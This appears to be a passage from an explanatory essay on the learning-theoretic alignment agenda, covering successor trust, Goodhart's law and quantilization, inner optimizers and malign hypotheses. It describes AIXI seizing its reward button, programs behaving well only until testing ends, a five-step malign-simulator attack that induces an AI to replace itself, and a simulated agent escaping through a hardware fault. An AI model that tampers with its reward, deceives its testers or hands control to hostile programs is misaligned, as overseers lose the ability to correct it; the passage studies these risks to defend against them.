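A learner doesn't need a proof to trust a successor. Kosoy told Filan that an agent that can handle non-realizability and reason about computations can also reason about building an agent smarter than itself. Imprecise hypotheses seem well suited to this, because they can describe what a successor achieves without describing what it does. For instance, the hypothesis might be that a chess program wins at least 80 percent of its games. The agent can test this by letting the program play a few hundred games, and it doesn't have to predict the program's moves to trust it.

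But the agent can't test a permanent handover the same way, because a successor that behaves well in trials may behave differently once nobody can take back control. The infra-Bayesian update rule doesn't settle whether to trust the successor either, because a successor is supposed to reason better than the agent, not just to have observed more.

So for a learner, part of the difficulty is non-realizability, since the successor is too complex to simulate, and the rest comes from traps. The Löbian obstacle is different because it would stop even a proof-based agent with a complete model of its world. Kosoy claims to have a framework for studying successors, and Demski and Garrabrant report partial results, but neither side claims a solution.

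### When the goal is slightly wrong

A successor also needs the right goal. People can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they specify a proxy that usually correlates with it. Goodhart's law is that a proxy tends to stop correlating with the goal once someone optimizes for it. Demski and Garrabrant describe several ways this happens.

The proxy may simply be noisy. Suppose the true values of some options follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds or subtracts 10 at random. An option that scores 9 is almost certainly worth −1, and an option that scores −8 is almost certainly worth 2. An agent that picks the higher score gets the worse option, while a Bayesian agent that knows how the noise works picks the better one. That correction depends on realizability, because it is only as good as the agent's model of the noise. Realizability matters even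 more when hard optimization leads to unfamiliar situations where the proxy no longer works at all, since the agent may rank a plan highest because its prior is wrong about that plan.

The agent may also mistake a correlation for a cause, like someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain, or another agent may deliberately manipulate the proxy.

Yet a perfect model of the world would not remove the problem. If programmers reward AIXI by pressing a button, its best strategy is to seize the button, and understanding the world better helps it do so. Demski and Garrabrant point to a design that helps, in which the agent scores its plans with its current reward function instead of predicting what rewards it will receive. A plan to tamper with the function then scores badly. But somebody still has to specify the function, and that is a problem with the goal rather than the hypothesis class. Kosoy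 treats a corrupted reward signal as another trap, which a sane advisor would avoid.

Learning theory is more useful when a designer can limit how wrong the proxy is. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, in which the agent uses the proxy to score plans drawn from a distribution *P* that the designer trusts, keeps the top fraction *f*, and picks one of these at random rather than taking the plan with the highest score. If the proxy overrates plans from *P* by at most *c* on average, it overrates the agent's pick by at most *c*/*f* on average, even if all the error falls on the top fraction.

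Suppose there are 100 equally trusted plans and *c* is 0.01. The highest-scoring plan scores 0.95, but if all the error falls on it, the proxy overrates it by 1, so its guaranteed value is only −0.05. The top ten plans score 0.90 on average, and the proxy overrates a random pick from them by at most 0.1 on average, so the pick is guaranteed to be worth at least 0.80 on average.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes quantilization as a special case of infra-Bayesianism. One can see the connection by applying the worst-case rule to the errors. If the agent picks plan *x* with probability *q*(*x*), and *V* is the proxy, then

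$$\min_{\text{errors}} \mathbb{E}_q[\text{true value}] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_q[V] \;-\; c \cdot \max_x \frac{q(x)}{P(x)}$$

where the minimum is over all errors that average at most *c* under *P*. The last term penalizes the agent for picking any plan much more often than *P* would. If no plan may be more than 1/*f* times as likely as under *P*, the best choice is to pick at random from the top fraction *f*, which is quantilization. The argument requires that the errors can't depend on the outcome of the random draw, and Appel and Kosoy usually exclude this kind of private randomness.

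Somebody also has to supply *P* and *c*, and the agent can't learn *c* by watching the proxy. A quantilizer also has no special reason to build successors that quantilize. Kosoy would prefer an AI that works out its user's goals. In her proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, the AI finds the user among the programs the world is running and infers which goals that program pursues. She calls the proposal informal, and neither side claims to have solved the problem of over-optimized proxies.

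### Optimizers inside the agent

Dividing up a problem and searching for a solution can both create subsystems that work against the agent. A house-building agent might set up a subsystem whose only goal is to build stairs. Machine learning searches a huge space of programs for one that, say, translates well. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a rich enough space contains programs that are optimizers, whose goals only happened to fit the task during the search. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction but produced people, who want many other things. A clever enough program might even behave well only until testing ends.

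Testing offers little protection against this. Suppose a program must print only 1s, and a single 0 is a catastrophe. Some programs of a given length print 1s for a very long time before they print a 0. To rule this out by observation alone, a tester would have to watch for longer than the longest such delay, which grows faster with program length than any computable function. Restricting the search to fast programs doesn't help, because a fast program can also print 1s for a long time before its first 0.

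In learning theory, the programs that a search might find correspond to hypotheses. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* accordingly treats hostile subsystems as malign hypotheses, which behave like agents trying to steer the learner. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a simplicity prior could give such hypotheses a great deal of weight. Kosoy explained to Filan how an attack might work:

1. Intelligent beings in a universe with simple laws want to influence ours, and know that people here are building a powerful AI.
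2. They simulate what the AI observes, and record the result somewhere that is easy to specify in their physics, such as the spins of certain electrons.
3. The AI compares this hypothesis with the true one, which needs long bridge rules to locate its camera. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, it starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight.
4. The simulation matches reality until a critical moment. Then it shows something terrible happening unless the AI replaces itself with a program that the simulators have chosen.
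5. The AI replaces itself. The prediction turns out to be false, but the AI that could have learned from it is gone.

Kosoy admits this sounds absurd, but finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it. In a variant Filan mentioned, the simulation threatens disaster if the AI ever departs from a certain policy, so the AI never does and never finds out whether the threat is real. An AI that only makes forecasts isn't safe either, because a false forecast could lead people to do something irreversible.

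The bounded-loss guarantee for Bayesian mixtures doesn't prevent any of this. Suppose the malign hypothesis has 1,000 times the weight of the true one and makes the same predictions until the critical moment. The learner then gives the actual outcome a probability of about one in a thousand, loses about ten bits, and drops the malign hypothesis. Its total loss stays within the bound, which limits prediction error but not the harm an error can cause. The true hypothesis is in the learner's hypothesis class, so non-realizability doesn't cause the failure. The attack works because the prior favours the wrong hypothesis and the world contains a trap.

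An advisor might help. A delegating agent asks for advice when its hypotheses disagree about whether an action is safe, and here they disagree at the critical moment. But Kosoy's algorithm drops improbable hypotheses, so if the true one began with 2^(−100) times the weight of its rival, the algorithm would drop it at the start. Her theorem avoids this by giving all hypotheses equal weight, which a simplicity prior can't do.

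Her main remedy is physicalism, which eliminates bridge rules. She sees the attack as a failure of agreement: the AI and its user have much the same evidence but reach different conclusions because each judges simplicity from its own position. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. If one such agent, Alice, closely watches another, Bob, anyone who simulates Alice's experience must also simulate Bob. As a physicalist, Bob therefore takes the simulation as seriously as Alice does.

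Such agreement would show only that the AI was no more easily fooled than its user, not that it was right. That may be as much as the user can ask. The conjecture was informal when Kosoy published it in 2023, and she discussed several weak points. A crude imitation of the user might be enough for simulators, and people may not reason as physicalists. The AI's prior may also differ from the user's. Experience would correct that difference in a world without traps, but not necessarily in ours.

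A metacognitive agent might also run a program that simulates a hostile agent, which could then escape through a hardware fault. Kosoy suggests that slightly randomizing the code on each run could make guarantees possible in this case, but has not proved any.

Her translation of subsystems into hypotheses also leaves out the subsystem that cares only about stairs, which the agent creates deliberately to divide up its work. Demski and Garrabrant think this case might not be very hard for an agent that already knows how to pass on its goals reliably, so solving it depends on the unsolved problem of trusting a successor.
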